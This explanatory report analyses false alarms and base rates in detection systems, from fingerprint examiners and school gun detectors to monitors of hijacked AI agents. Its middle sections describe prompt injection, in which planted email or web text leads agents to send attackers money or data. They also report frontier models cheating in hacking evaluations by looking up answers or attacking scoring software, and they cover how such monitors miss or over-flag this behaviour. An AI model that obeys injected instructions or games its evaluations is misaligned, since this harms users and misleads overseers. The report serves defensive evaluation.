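Monson and colleagues think their error rates may be an upper limit for ordinary casework. They chose guns and steel ammunition that leave confusing or faint marks, and many of the guns had barrels or slides made one after another, so different guns left similar marks. They also asked the volunteer examiners not to use their laboratories' usual quality checks, which would probably have caught some mistakes. A few examiners made most of the errors. Ten of the 173 made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and about 80% made no error of either kind with bullets.

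The average error rate doesn't apply to every examiner. The worst performer identified 4 of 18 non-matching bullets as matches, so a defendant's risk depends heavily on who does the comparison. The examiners were also volunteers. Of the 256 who expressed interest, 173 took part, and those who dropped out may have included people who doubted their own skill.

Everyone who took part knew it was a test. Thompson argues that examiners may set their thresholds differently in casework, so error rates from such studies may not hold there. In a test, nobody can be sent to prison, no detective is waiting for an answer, and an inconclusive result has no consequences. In casework, an examiner may know about the other evidence and feel pressure to settle the matter, which would lower the threshold. But fear of convicting an innocent person could instead make an examiner stricter than in a test. One study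 found that even in similar conditions, examiners changed their conclusion about 10% of the time when they saw the same prints again. The upper limit that Monson and colleagues suggest holds only if examiners' thresholds were no stricter in the test than in their daily work, which the test couldn't measure.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science has recommended that laboratories slip samples of known origin into normal casework, so that examiners don't know when they are being tested. Monson and colleagues considered doing this but decided against it, because test samples could get mixed up with real evidence and because research rules required the examiners' informed consent.

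## How do detectors of cyberattacks and hijacked AI agents perform when attacks are rare?

About ten years after Axelsson calculated how few false alarms an intrusion detector must produce to be useful, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why so few organizations used the machine-learning detectors that researchers published. In *Outside the Closed World*, they argued that most machine learning relies on a *closed-world assumption*, the assumption that the training examples cover every kind of case the program will meet. This assumption fails on computer networks because attackers invent new methods and harmless traffic keeps changing.

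Other researchers then found faults in the tests. In *TESSERACT*, Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) showed that two biases inflated the published results of malware classifiers. Test sets contained unrealistic proportions of malware, and some researchers trained classifiers on newer programs than they used for testing. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Daniel Arp and colleagues (2022) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences. Their list of ten common mistakes includes the base-rate fallacy and reliance on *spurious correlations*, features that happen to separate threats from benign cases in one dataset but not elsewhere.

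Research on hijacked AI agents is much newer and has repeated several of these mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed attacks with benign examples. Only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, such as AUROC, and six included no test on data from a second source. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

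### A 2% attack rate

An AI agent calls tools such as a mail client, a payment service or a web browser, and reads what they return. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent that obeys them may send the attacker money or data. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of tool calls after a session ends and refer suspicious sessions to an analyst.

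The study's main test data came from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. About half of the test pool was attacks, with 831 hijacked sessions and 825 benign ones. Discarding hijacked sessions to simulate a 2% attack rate would have left only about 17 of them. An earlier version of the study did this, and the margin of error for one detector was about two and a half times as wide.

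Instead, they kept every session and changed the weights. They first set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. They then measured sensitivity on the hijacked test sessions and the false positive rate on the benign ones, and put both into the precision formula with a base rate of 2%. The same method gives a version of AUPRC for any base rate. If *s* and *f* are the sensitivity and the false positive rate at the *k*-th threshold, counting from the strictest, then

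$$\text{AUPRC}(\pi) = \sum_k (s_k - s_{k-1})\,\frac{\pi s_k}{\pi s_k + (1-\pi) f_k}$$

Each term multiplies the extra share of attacks caught at that threshold by the precision the detector would have there at base rate π. Both the formula and this method assume that attacks and benign sessions look the same in the field as in the test.

The table shows the results for 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked. Unlike the other detectors, AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It flags a session if the model finds any such action, and Abbasi and colleagues used that rule unchanged.

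| What the detector uses | AUROC | Hijacked sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged | Alarms per 1,000 sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, such as the number of tool calls | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Behavior and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Behavior and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
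| All the text in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |

If 2% of sessions are hijacked, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raises about 12 false alarms for each real one. If 1 session in 1,000 were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. The 2% rate is a guess. Abbasi and colleagues calculated most of their results for rates between 1% and 10%, and chose the 1% lower limit because of the size of their test pool.

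The mix of benign sessions mattered as much as the base rate. Some of AgentDrift's benign sessions are "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary benign sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every benign session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were hard. The 7.6% precision in the table comes from a test pool in which 27% of the benign sessions were hard, and nobody knows the proportion in a real company's traffic.

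The same detector flagged 21.8% of the sessions in which an attacker planted instructions and the agent ignored them. A security team might want to know about these failed attacks, but in this test a flag on one would be a false alarm.

### Detectors that learned the benchmark

The nearly perfect text detector had mostly learned patterns in how AgentDrift was written. Its strongest sign that a session was benign was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and 5% of hijacked ones. The year has nothing to do with whether an attacker controls an agent, so this is a spurious correlation of the kind Arp and colleagues described.

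Abbasi and colleagues then tested the AgentDrift detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. None of the five ranked its sessions better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52, and the text detector flagged no AgentDojo sessions. Detectors of the same five types trained on AgentDojo scored between 0.74 and 0.996 on unfamiliar tasks there, so the sessions did contain usable signals. But AgentDojo has its own shortcut, five fixed phrases that appear in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of its benign ones. A rule that only looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998.

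The study used only one pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction, and the two benchmarks differ in so many ways that the results don't show which difference caused the failure.

New tools cause similar problems within one benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of tools from the detectors at test time, as if a company had installed software the detectors had never seen. With every tool unfamiliar, the AUROC of the detector that reads the order of tool calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the simple behavior detector, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830. The order-based detector's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, fewer than 3% of its alarms would then be real, even if it caught every attack. Its training had never included an unknown tool, so it had not learned how to treat one. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training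 kept the false positive rate at 7% or below.

That remedy didn't solve the threshold problem in general. A detector that reads each step as text doesn't have this weakness, but the share of benign sessions it flagged rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three subject areas missing from its training data. In two others, it began to miss attacks instead. Abbasi and colleagues tried resetting the weaker detectors' thresholds, using 200 unlabeled sessions from the new area to match the old alarm rate. This reduced one detector's false alarms, but another then caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

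AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, did transfer. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. Abbasi and colleagues think it may do better because it judges whether an action serves the user, which is closer to what defines a hijacking. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo before releasing it, so these scores may overstate how well it transfers.

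Most of the monitor's alarms would still be false at a 2% attack rate. With Llama, it flagged 90% of hijacked and 17.3% of benign AgentDojo sessions, for a precision of 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of benign sessions, for a precision of 32%. That precision is based on about 15 false alarms among 392 benign sessions, and its margin of error runs from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the monitor with Claude flagged 31.3% of benign sessions. Testing on AgentDojo alone would lead someone to expect two false alarms for each real one, compared with about 18 from testing on AgentDrift alone.

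### What agent-safety monitors flag

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted how many alarms from existing agent-safety monitors were false. The table also includes counts from a larger benchmark they used as a second check.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
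| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG (4B) | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG (4B) | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |

The same version of AgentDoG was wrong in 45% of its alarms on one benchmark and 9% on another. These percentages depend on the share of unsafe sessions in each benchmark as well as on the quality of the monitor. Neither predicts what share of alarms would be false in ordinary use, where unsafe sessions are presumably much rarer.

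Across the first four rows, 271 alarms were real and 239 were false. If half the sessions tested were unsafe, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and at a base rate of 2%, roughly 2% of alarms would be real. If one in five was unsafe, the ratio was about 4.5, and roughly 8% of alarms would be real at the same base rate.

Raising the threshold would help little, because the monitors gave real and false alarms similar scores. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a second program to sort the alarms so that reviewers see those most likely to be false first. It learned from 40 sessions per setting that people had verified as safe. The monitor had flagged none of these sessions, so they included no false alarms. The method therefore shifts the safe examples toward the kind of session the monitor flags.

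On average, about 23 of the first 27 alarms in the sorted queue were false, compared with 12 when the monitors' own scores set the order. That is a clear gain, but those 23 are only about a tenth of the 239 false alarms, and the other four were real. Yan and colleagues intend the program to set the order of review without dismissing any alarms.

Reported error rates can also omit how much traffic a system sends to human reviewers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) analyzes a system that protects the connections between agents and their tools. In a single run, the system had a sensitivity of 94.77% and a false positive rate of 11.70% under one definition of an alarm, and 0.80% and 1.51% under another. The first pair gives a likelihood ratio of about 8, which yields 14% precision at a 2% attack rate. The second gives a ratio of about 0.5,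 so an alarm would be evidence against an attack. The system also sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer, which neither pair of rates shows.

A few evaluations do adjust for the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of unethical behavior by AI agents, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. It takes that figure from the share of user requests that are malicious, though it acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave. Some monitors had better-than-chance precision but missed more than a quarter of the unethical cases.

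The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wanted to measure how often models cheat in hacking exercises, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the scoring software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language-model monitor that reads each run and marks rule-breaking actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much cheating it misses by testing it on cases that people had identified by hand. AISI couldn't rely on asking the models, because they described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

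AISI doesn't publish how often its monitor misses cheating or wrongly flags honest runs. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases, but that holds only if the monitor rarely flags honest runs. Suppose 1% of runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 2.8% of runs, nearly three times the true rate of cheating. Testing the monitor only on known cheating cases can't reveal this problem, because those cases include no honest runs. Such a test may also overestimate the share of cheating the monitor catches, if the cases people found by hand were the more obvious ones.

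### Deepfakes and generated images

Researchers who study fake media have begun to recalculate precision for low base rates. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, describe a hypothetical defense against impostors on calls that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions proceed. The detector in the first table of counts has the same error rates, and about 8% of its alarms were correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The defense's precision is 47.6% if 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, and 0.9% if 1 in 10,000 is. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, uses the same error rates to make the same point for a base rate of 1%.

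Ho and colleagues suggest raising the base rate by checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers. They also point out that detecting a fake may not prevent fraud, because the warning may come too late or the person may ignore it. In one attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, the person on the other end stopped the fraud without a detector by asking a question that relied on shared knowledge.

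Those error rates are hypothetical, but *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports measured ones for a system that combines scores from three detectors of AI-generated images. On 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, the system and its best component were each right 94.7% of the time, but the system wrongly flagged 66 real photographs and the component flagged 7.

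| Share of images that are AI-generated | Precision of the best component | Precision of the combined system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 57% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 1.4% |

A buyer comparing accuracy on the balanced set would see no difference between them. Even the results in the better column are optimistic, because every real photograph in the set had been compressed with one setting and every generated face with another. A program could have told them apart from the compression alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither the system nor any of its components did demonstrably better than chance.

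Singh and colleagues also found a hidden prior assumption in the combined system. A detector with no evidence should return the base rate in its training data, which here was about 50%. When they fed the combining program an input with every score missing, it returned a 99.95% probability that the image was AI-generated. The problem also affected the verdict on a real one-pixel image. Four of its five scores were missing and the fifth gave a 2% probability that it was generated, but the combined probability was 99.85%. The training data contained no missing scores, so the program's response to them was arbitrary. Singh and colleagues propose that the system give no verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector have worked.

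In *REALIS* (2026), a collection of real and generated images for testing detectors, the usual cutoff of 0.5 gave false positive rates from under 0.05% to 59%, depending on the detector, with an average of 16%. The detector with the highest rate still ranked second by F1 on the hardest images, because F1 ignores real images that a detector correctly leaves alone. If 1% of images were generated, fewer than 2% of that detector's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every generated image.

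A threshold that gives few false positives on benchmark data may give more in use. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors of machine-written text with thresholds that gave 1% false positives on benchmark text by human writers. The rates were higher on ordinary web pages, though somewhat overstated because any machine-written text in the comparison pages counted as a false positive. The errors also clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them. If so, many pages on one site could be wrongly flagged even when the average false positive rate is low.

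### Telling a language model to expect a threat

Language models increasingly act as the judge in these systems, usually with instructions to look for something bad. People's thresholds shift with what they expect to find, so the wording of the instructions might shift a model's threshold too.

In the most direct test, which used texts rather than threats, Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) asked open language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied the share they were told was AI-written. By Bayes' rule, a model's odds that a text is AI-written should change by the same factor as the stated odds. Pretrained models changed their odds by less than this, while most models trained further as assistants changed theirs by more. The models' answers often separated the two kinds of text poorly, so the stated share was influencing judgments with little other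 basis.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, studied eight models that look for security flaws in programs, keeping the code the same and varying the prompt. Some prompts asked the model to verify that the code met security standards, and others asked it to identify threats. Some attributed the code to a senior security engineer, and others to a newly hired junior developer. A third kind of prompt included the verdict of an earlier analysis.

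All eight models changed some verdicts. Task wording had the largest effect, with an average susceptibility of 33.2%, followed by the earlier verdict at 23.5% and the author at 18.4%. Alarming context generally made models flag more code, though a few models reacted the opposite way to the author or the earlier verdict. Sensitivity and the false positive rate moved by nearly equal amounts, while precision barely changed. Models that switched their answer to "vulnerable" often couldn't point to the flaw. The alarming prompts therefore seem to have moved the threshold for flagging code without improving the models' ability to find flaws.

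Some systems pass one detector's alarms to a language model for a second opinion. If the model leans toward "vulnerable" because the first detector did, treating their agreement as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice. The same problem arises when a fingerprint examiner has heard about a confession.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies signal detection theory to chatbots that refuse unsafe requests, treating a refusal as an alarm. As its title indicates, a model's standing instructions affected its readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

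This evidence is thin because none of the three experiments tested a monitor of AI agents, and only Laubrock varied a stated base rate. The experiments make it plausible that a monitor told to look for hijacking flags more benign sessions than one given neutral instructions, but they can't show how many more. They also don't show whether telling a monitor the true, low attack rate would make it better calibrated or just make it miss more attacks.

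### Misuse classifiers on real traffic

AI companies run classifiers that block dangerous requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. They can test these classifiers on their own users' messages, nearly all of which are harmless. The share of messages that a classifier blocks is therefore close to its false positive rate, and slightly above it if some of those messages were dangerous.

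Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. They raised the share of real traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor with a refusal rate of 0.05%. Both figures are far lower than the agent monitors' rates, and both were measured in the setting where the classifiers are used.

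If each version caught 90% of dangerous messages, which is an assumption made here for illustration, their precision would be as follows.

| Share of messages that are dangerous | Precision at 0.38% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 71% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 15% |

At an attack rate of 1 in 1,000, most of the newer classifier's alarms could be correct, which few detectors of any kind achieve. At 1 in 10,000, most of its alarms would be false.

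The rate of false alarms also varies widely between users, which the average does not show. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones could not tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

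Other companies' and researchers' classifiers also block more benign prompts when those prompts are deliberately difficult, though to varying degrees. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how much more often a classifier blocks harmful prompts than benign ones. For one text classifier, the gap was 87 percentage points with ordinary benign prompts and 22 with difficult ones. Since the harmful prompts were the same, its false positive rate must have been 65 points higher on the difficult set. For another, the gap shrank by only 9 points, from 80 to 71.

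A refusal rate measured on all of a company's users may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on a service for professional chemists. If their questions resembled those in GPQA and 1 in 1,000 was dangerous, a classifier with a 26% false positive rate would raise about 290 false alarms for each correct one, even at 90% sensitivity.

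## What have gun detectors and similar systems done in public use?

Schools, transit systems and police forces that run detectors usually log each alarm and what it turned out to be. That log is enough to calculate precision. The false positive rate also requires a count of the harmless cases examined, which operators of cameras and microphones seldom have. Sensitivity requires a count of the threats that set off no alarm, and operators may learn of a missed gun only when someone fires it.

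### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, software that searches ordinary security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, introduced it in 2023 and had it running in all 165 schools by spring 2024 (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district counts more than 7,000 connected cameras, while The Baltimore Banner reports that the state inspector general counted 9,500. The contract costs $2.6 million over three years.

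Omnilert's monitoring staff review detections that score above a set threshold and forward some of them to Baltimore County Public Schools. The district's trained safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other employees receive the same messages, but only for their information, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

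On the evening of October 20, 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. The students' lawyers say Omnilert's software put the probability of a gun at 90% (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). That figure is hard to believe, because almost no alerts in the district involve a dangerous weapon. Omnilert's staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. The district gives this timeline.

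| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

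*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the students' complaint, which describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the search found nothing.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which had received several complaints about the system, published its findings the following month. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. She or he noticed the cancellation message only after speaking to the police, and investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook it. The office recommended that the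 district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Officials said administrators had been trained before the system went live, but produced no attendance logs.

The inspector general also concluded that the software hadn't shown bias, because it detects objects and doesn't consider race. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Allen's grandfather disagrees. But a detector that never considers race can still raise more false alarms for one group, for example if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin or clothing. Checking for this would require counting the false alarms and the people filmed in each group.

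Omnilert says its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. The district makes a similar case, and the timeline partly supports it, since trained reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes. But their speed doesn't show how they would treat a real gun, and people who mostly see false alarms tend to become stricter about what they count as a threat. The failure came from sending unreviewed alerts to people who could call the police themselves.

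### Why "99% false" and "fewer than 1% needed police" differ

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials and officers, alleging unlawful searches and negligence, among other claims. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. In the complaint, the students accuse officials of adopting the system "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts," as quoted by Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*.

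The students also allege that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, citing the inspector general. Matthews points out that the inspector general's findings were more specific. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required the district to notify the police. If both figures describe the same stream of detections, they combine as follows:

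| Stage | Per 100,000 objects flagged by the software |
|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring service forwards an alert | 4,000 |
| The district has to notify the police | fewer than 40 |

The lawsuit counts every forwarded alert that didn't require the police as false. Some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A teacher can confiscate a toy pistol without calling the police, but the camera did find something shaped like a gun. An officer's own sidearm would be a correct detection that needed no call. The share of forwarded alerts that were plain mistakes is therefore probably lower than 99%. A call to the police doesn't prove there was a real gun either, since a convincing replica could justify one.

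The lawsuit's percentage would be higher if it covered everything the software flagged, including the objects that Omnilert's own staff discarded. More than 99.96% of those detections led to no police notification. The lawsuit's percentage applies to a district that buys the software with the monitoring service, while the 99.96% figure applies to a district that buys the software alone.

Both percentages are shares of alarms, not of harmless scenes, so neither is a false positive rate. The inspector general said only that thousands of alerts were forwarded, so suppose there were 5,000 over two years. With 7,000 cameras, each camera would have sent an alert only about once every three years, but the district's staff would have received about seven alerts a day, and fewer than 50 in two years would have required the police.

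Operators could see up to 50 incidents serious enough for the police as a good result. Julian Jones, a county councilman who had demanded a review after the Kenwood incident, said that officials showed him examples of the system capturing information "that helped prevent bad outcomes." The joint statement that quotes him doesn't describe those cases or give their number. These figures can't show the system's sensitivity, because they count alerts and leave out any guns that the cameras missed.

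### A gun the cameras allegedly missed

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's gun detection system. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system, Matthews reports. The lawsuit alleges that the software was running but didn't detect the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on these allegations.

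A detector with a sensitivity of 90% would miss one gun in ten, so a single miss doesn't show whether a detector is good or useless. Estimating sensitivity would require a list of the guns carried past the cameras, including those that no one fired or found, and a decision about which guns to count. Omnilert says its product identifies visible firearms, so the company could leave a pistol that stayed in a bag until the last second out of the count. Parents who hear that a school has gun detection may assume that it covers every gun in the building.

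The students in Maryland and Tennessee are suing Omnilert over opposite errors, a false alarm and a missed gun, and the company couldn't reduce both kinds of error by moving its detection threshold. Better procedures could reduce the harm from false alarms without changing the software.

### A Wi-Fi detector that was supposed to be 95% accurate

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania deactivated a different kind of weapons detector in 2026 after a pilot. The system, Wi-AI, is made by CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and their belongings disturb radio waves, and software looks for patterns associated with concealed weapons. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

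The hope had been that Wi-AI would be 95% accurate, which could have made it the school's primary security system. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield was a testing site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency." The district will get a refund and keep using its walk-through detectors.

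Even if Wi-AI had reached 95% accuracy, the school would still have needed to know how often it missed weapons and how often it raised false alarms, because accuracy combines the two. The table shows three hypothetical detectors that each get 95% of verdicts right in a test on equal numbers of armed and unarmed people, and what each would do at a school where 1,500 students arrive every morning.

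| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy on the balanced test | False alarms per morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 75 |
| 100% | 10% | 95% | 150 |

The first detector might be worth buying. If one student a year brought a gun, the second would raise roughly 13,500 false alarms per gun over a 180-day school year. The third would delay people at the entrance every day.

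If the 95% came from ordinary school mornings instead, it would depend almost entirely on the false alarms, about 75 a day. With one gun in 270,000 arrivals, the percentage would look the same whether the detector caught the gun or missed it.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show who sets off the alarms. Students bring the same binders and bottles to school every day, so most of the 75 students flagged on Monday could be flagged again on Tuesday. Staff might then start waving those students through, and would miss a gun if one of them brought one.

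Hempfield's pilot has no published counts of students scanned, alarms or weapons, so neither error rate can be calculated from it. But before relying on the detector, the school learned that it confused everyday objects with weapons.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York City police tested walk-through scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations. The scanners use electromagnetic fields and software to distinguish weapons from things like keys and phones, so people don't have to empty their pockets. In October, the police department reported 2,749 scans in 30 days. Alarms led officers to 12 knives and no guns, and another 118 alarms were false.

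The false positive rate was 4.3%, and precision was 9% if every knife counts as a threat. The police didn't say how many of the knives were illegal to carry. If only guns count, all 130 alarms were false. The subway has more than three million riders on a typical weekday, so scanning them all would produce roughly 130,000 false alarms a day at the same false positive rate, although the city never proposed this.

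Finding no guns in 2,749 scans doesn't prove that guns are extremely rare in the subway. Even if the scanners never missed a gun and 1 rider in 900 carried one, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The scanners' sensitivity is unknown because nobody searched the riders who passed through without an alarm. The pilot may also have deterred some people from bringing weapons, which these counts don't measure.

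Evolv's chief executive had told investors earlier that year that subways were a poor setting for the product. The company prefers to point to stadiums, hospitals and schools, and has reported that its scanners detect hundreds of guns a day across all its customers. That substantial number is the strongest part of the operators' case, but to judge the scanners, a buyer would also need the number of false alarms and an estimate of the guns they missed.

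In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Its complaint described a school where a student got a seven-inch knife past the scanners in 2022 and stabbed another student. School officials then raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the complaint. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some school customers cancel their contracts.

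### Audits of gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, which many American police departments have used, uses microphones mounted on buildings and poles to detect gunfire. Software locates a loud bang, and company employees decide whether it sounds like a gunshot before alerting the police. City auditors in Chicago and New York compared its alerts with what officers found at the scene.

| | Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | New York, June 2023 |
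|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 50,176 | 940 |
| Evidence of a gun crime, or confirmed shooting | 4,556 (9%) | 122 (13%) |
| Ruled unfounded | not separated | 47 (5%) |
| Unconfirmed | not separated | 771 (82%) |

Chicago's inspector general published its count in 2021, and New York's comptroller published its own in 2024. About 8,300 of the Chicago alerts had no recorded outcome. Excluding them raises the share of alerts with evidence of a gun crime to 11%.

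Many unconfirmed alerts may have been real, although critics of the system often describe them all as false. A gunshot can leave no victim, no witness and no shell casing that an officer can find in the dark. In the New York figures, precision could be anywhere from 13% to 95%, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunshots.

The company has advertised an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Those figures depend largely on police departments reporting mistakes, so an alert counts as correct if nobody complains about it. The company and its critics are both making assumptions about alerts whose cause was never confirmed. The company's 0.5% is also a share of alerts, whereas the false positive rate in the precision formula is the share of harmless bangs, such as fireworks and backfiring cars, that lead to an alert. No one knows how many harmless bangs the microphones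 picked up.

Some misses by gunshot detection systems are easier to count than misses by gun detectors, because police learn about many shootings from emergency calls or hospitals. The company guarantees that it will detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. A police department can check this against the shootings it knows about, but those are probably easier to hear than the rest, since someone else noticed them.

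Police departments value the alerts mainly because residents don't report every shooting, and an alert may get an officer to a wounded person sooner. In response to the audit, Chicago's police department said the system had detected hundreds of shootings that would otherwise have gone unreported. The alerts can provide these benefits even if officers find nothing after nine in ten of them.

Chicago's inspector general also found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in a neighborhood as a reason for stopping or searching people there. These officers were using unconfirmed alarms to estimate the base rate. If most alarms were false, their estimate was too high, and they were applying it to everyone on the street.

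### Live face recognition in Britain

British police use cameras that compare the faces of passersby with a watch list, usually of people wanted by the police or the courts. When the similarity between a face and a photograph on the list exceeds a threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who look at both pictures and decide whether to stop the person. Early results were poor, but the most recent are far better than those of any other system described here.

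| Deployment | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, Champions League final in Cardiff, 2017 | 2,470 | 173 | 7% |
| Metropolitan Police, six London trials, 2018–2019 | 42 | 8 | 19% |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 2,077 | 2,067 | 99.5% |

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed the London trials, calculated the second row from the matches that police could verify. The police instead divided the number of errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. Both calculations were correct, but the police figure was close to a false positive rate, while the researchers' figure was a precision.

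In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and recorded ten false alerts, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 315,000. At least 1 in 1,500 of the people scanned was on the watch list. At that base rate, half of the alerts would be correct if an alert were about 1,500 times as likely for a listed person as for anyone else. The actual ratio would be above 150,000 even if the cameras recognized only half of the listed people who walked past. A detector's alerts can therefore be mostly correct even when its targets are rare. Face recognition is easier than gun detection in one respect, because it looks for particular people whose photographs are already on file, while a gun can be any of thousands of objects seen from any angle.

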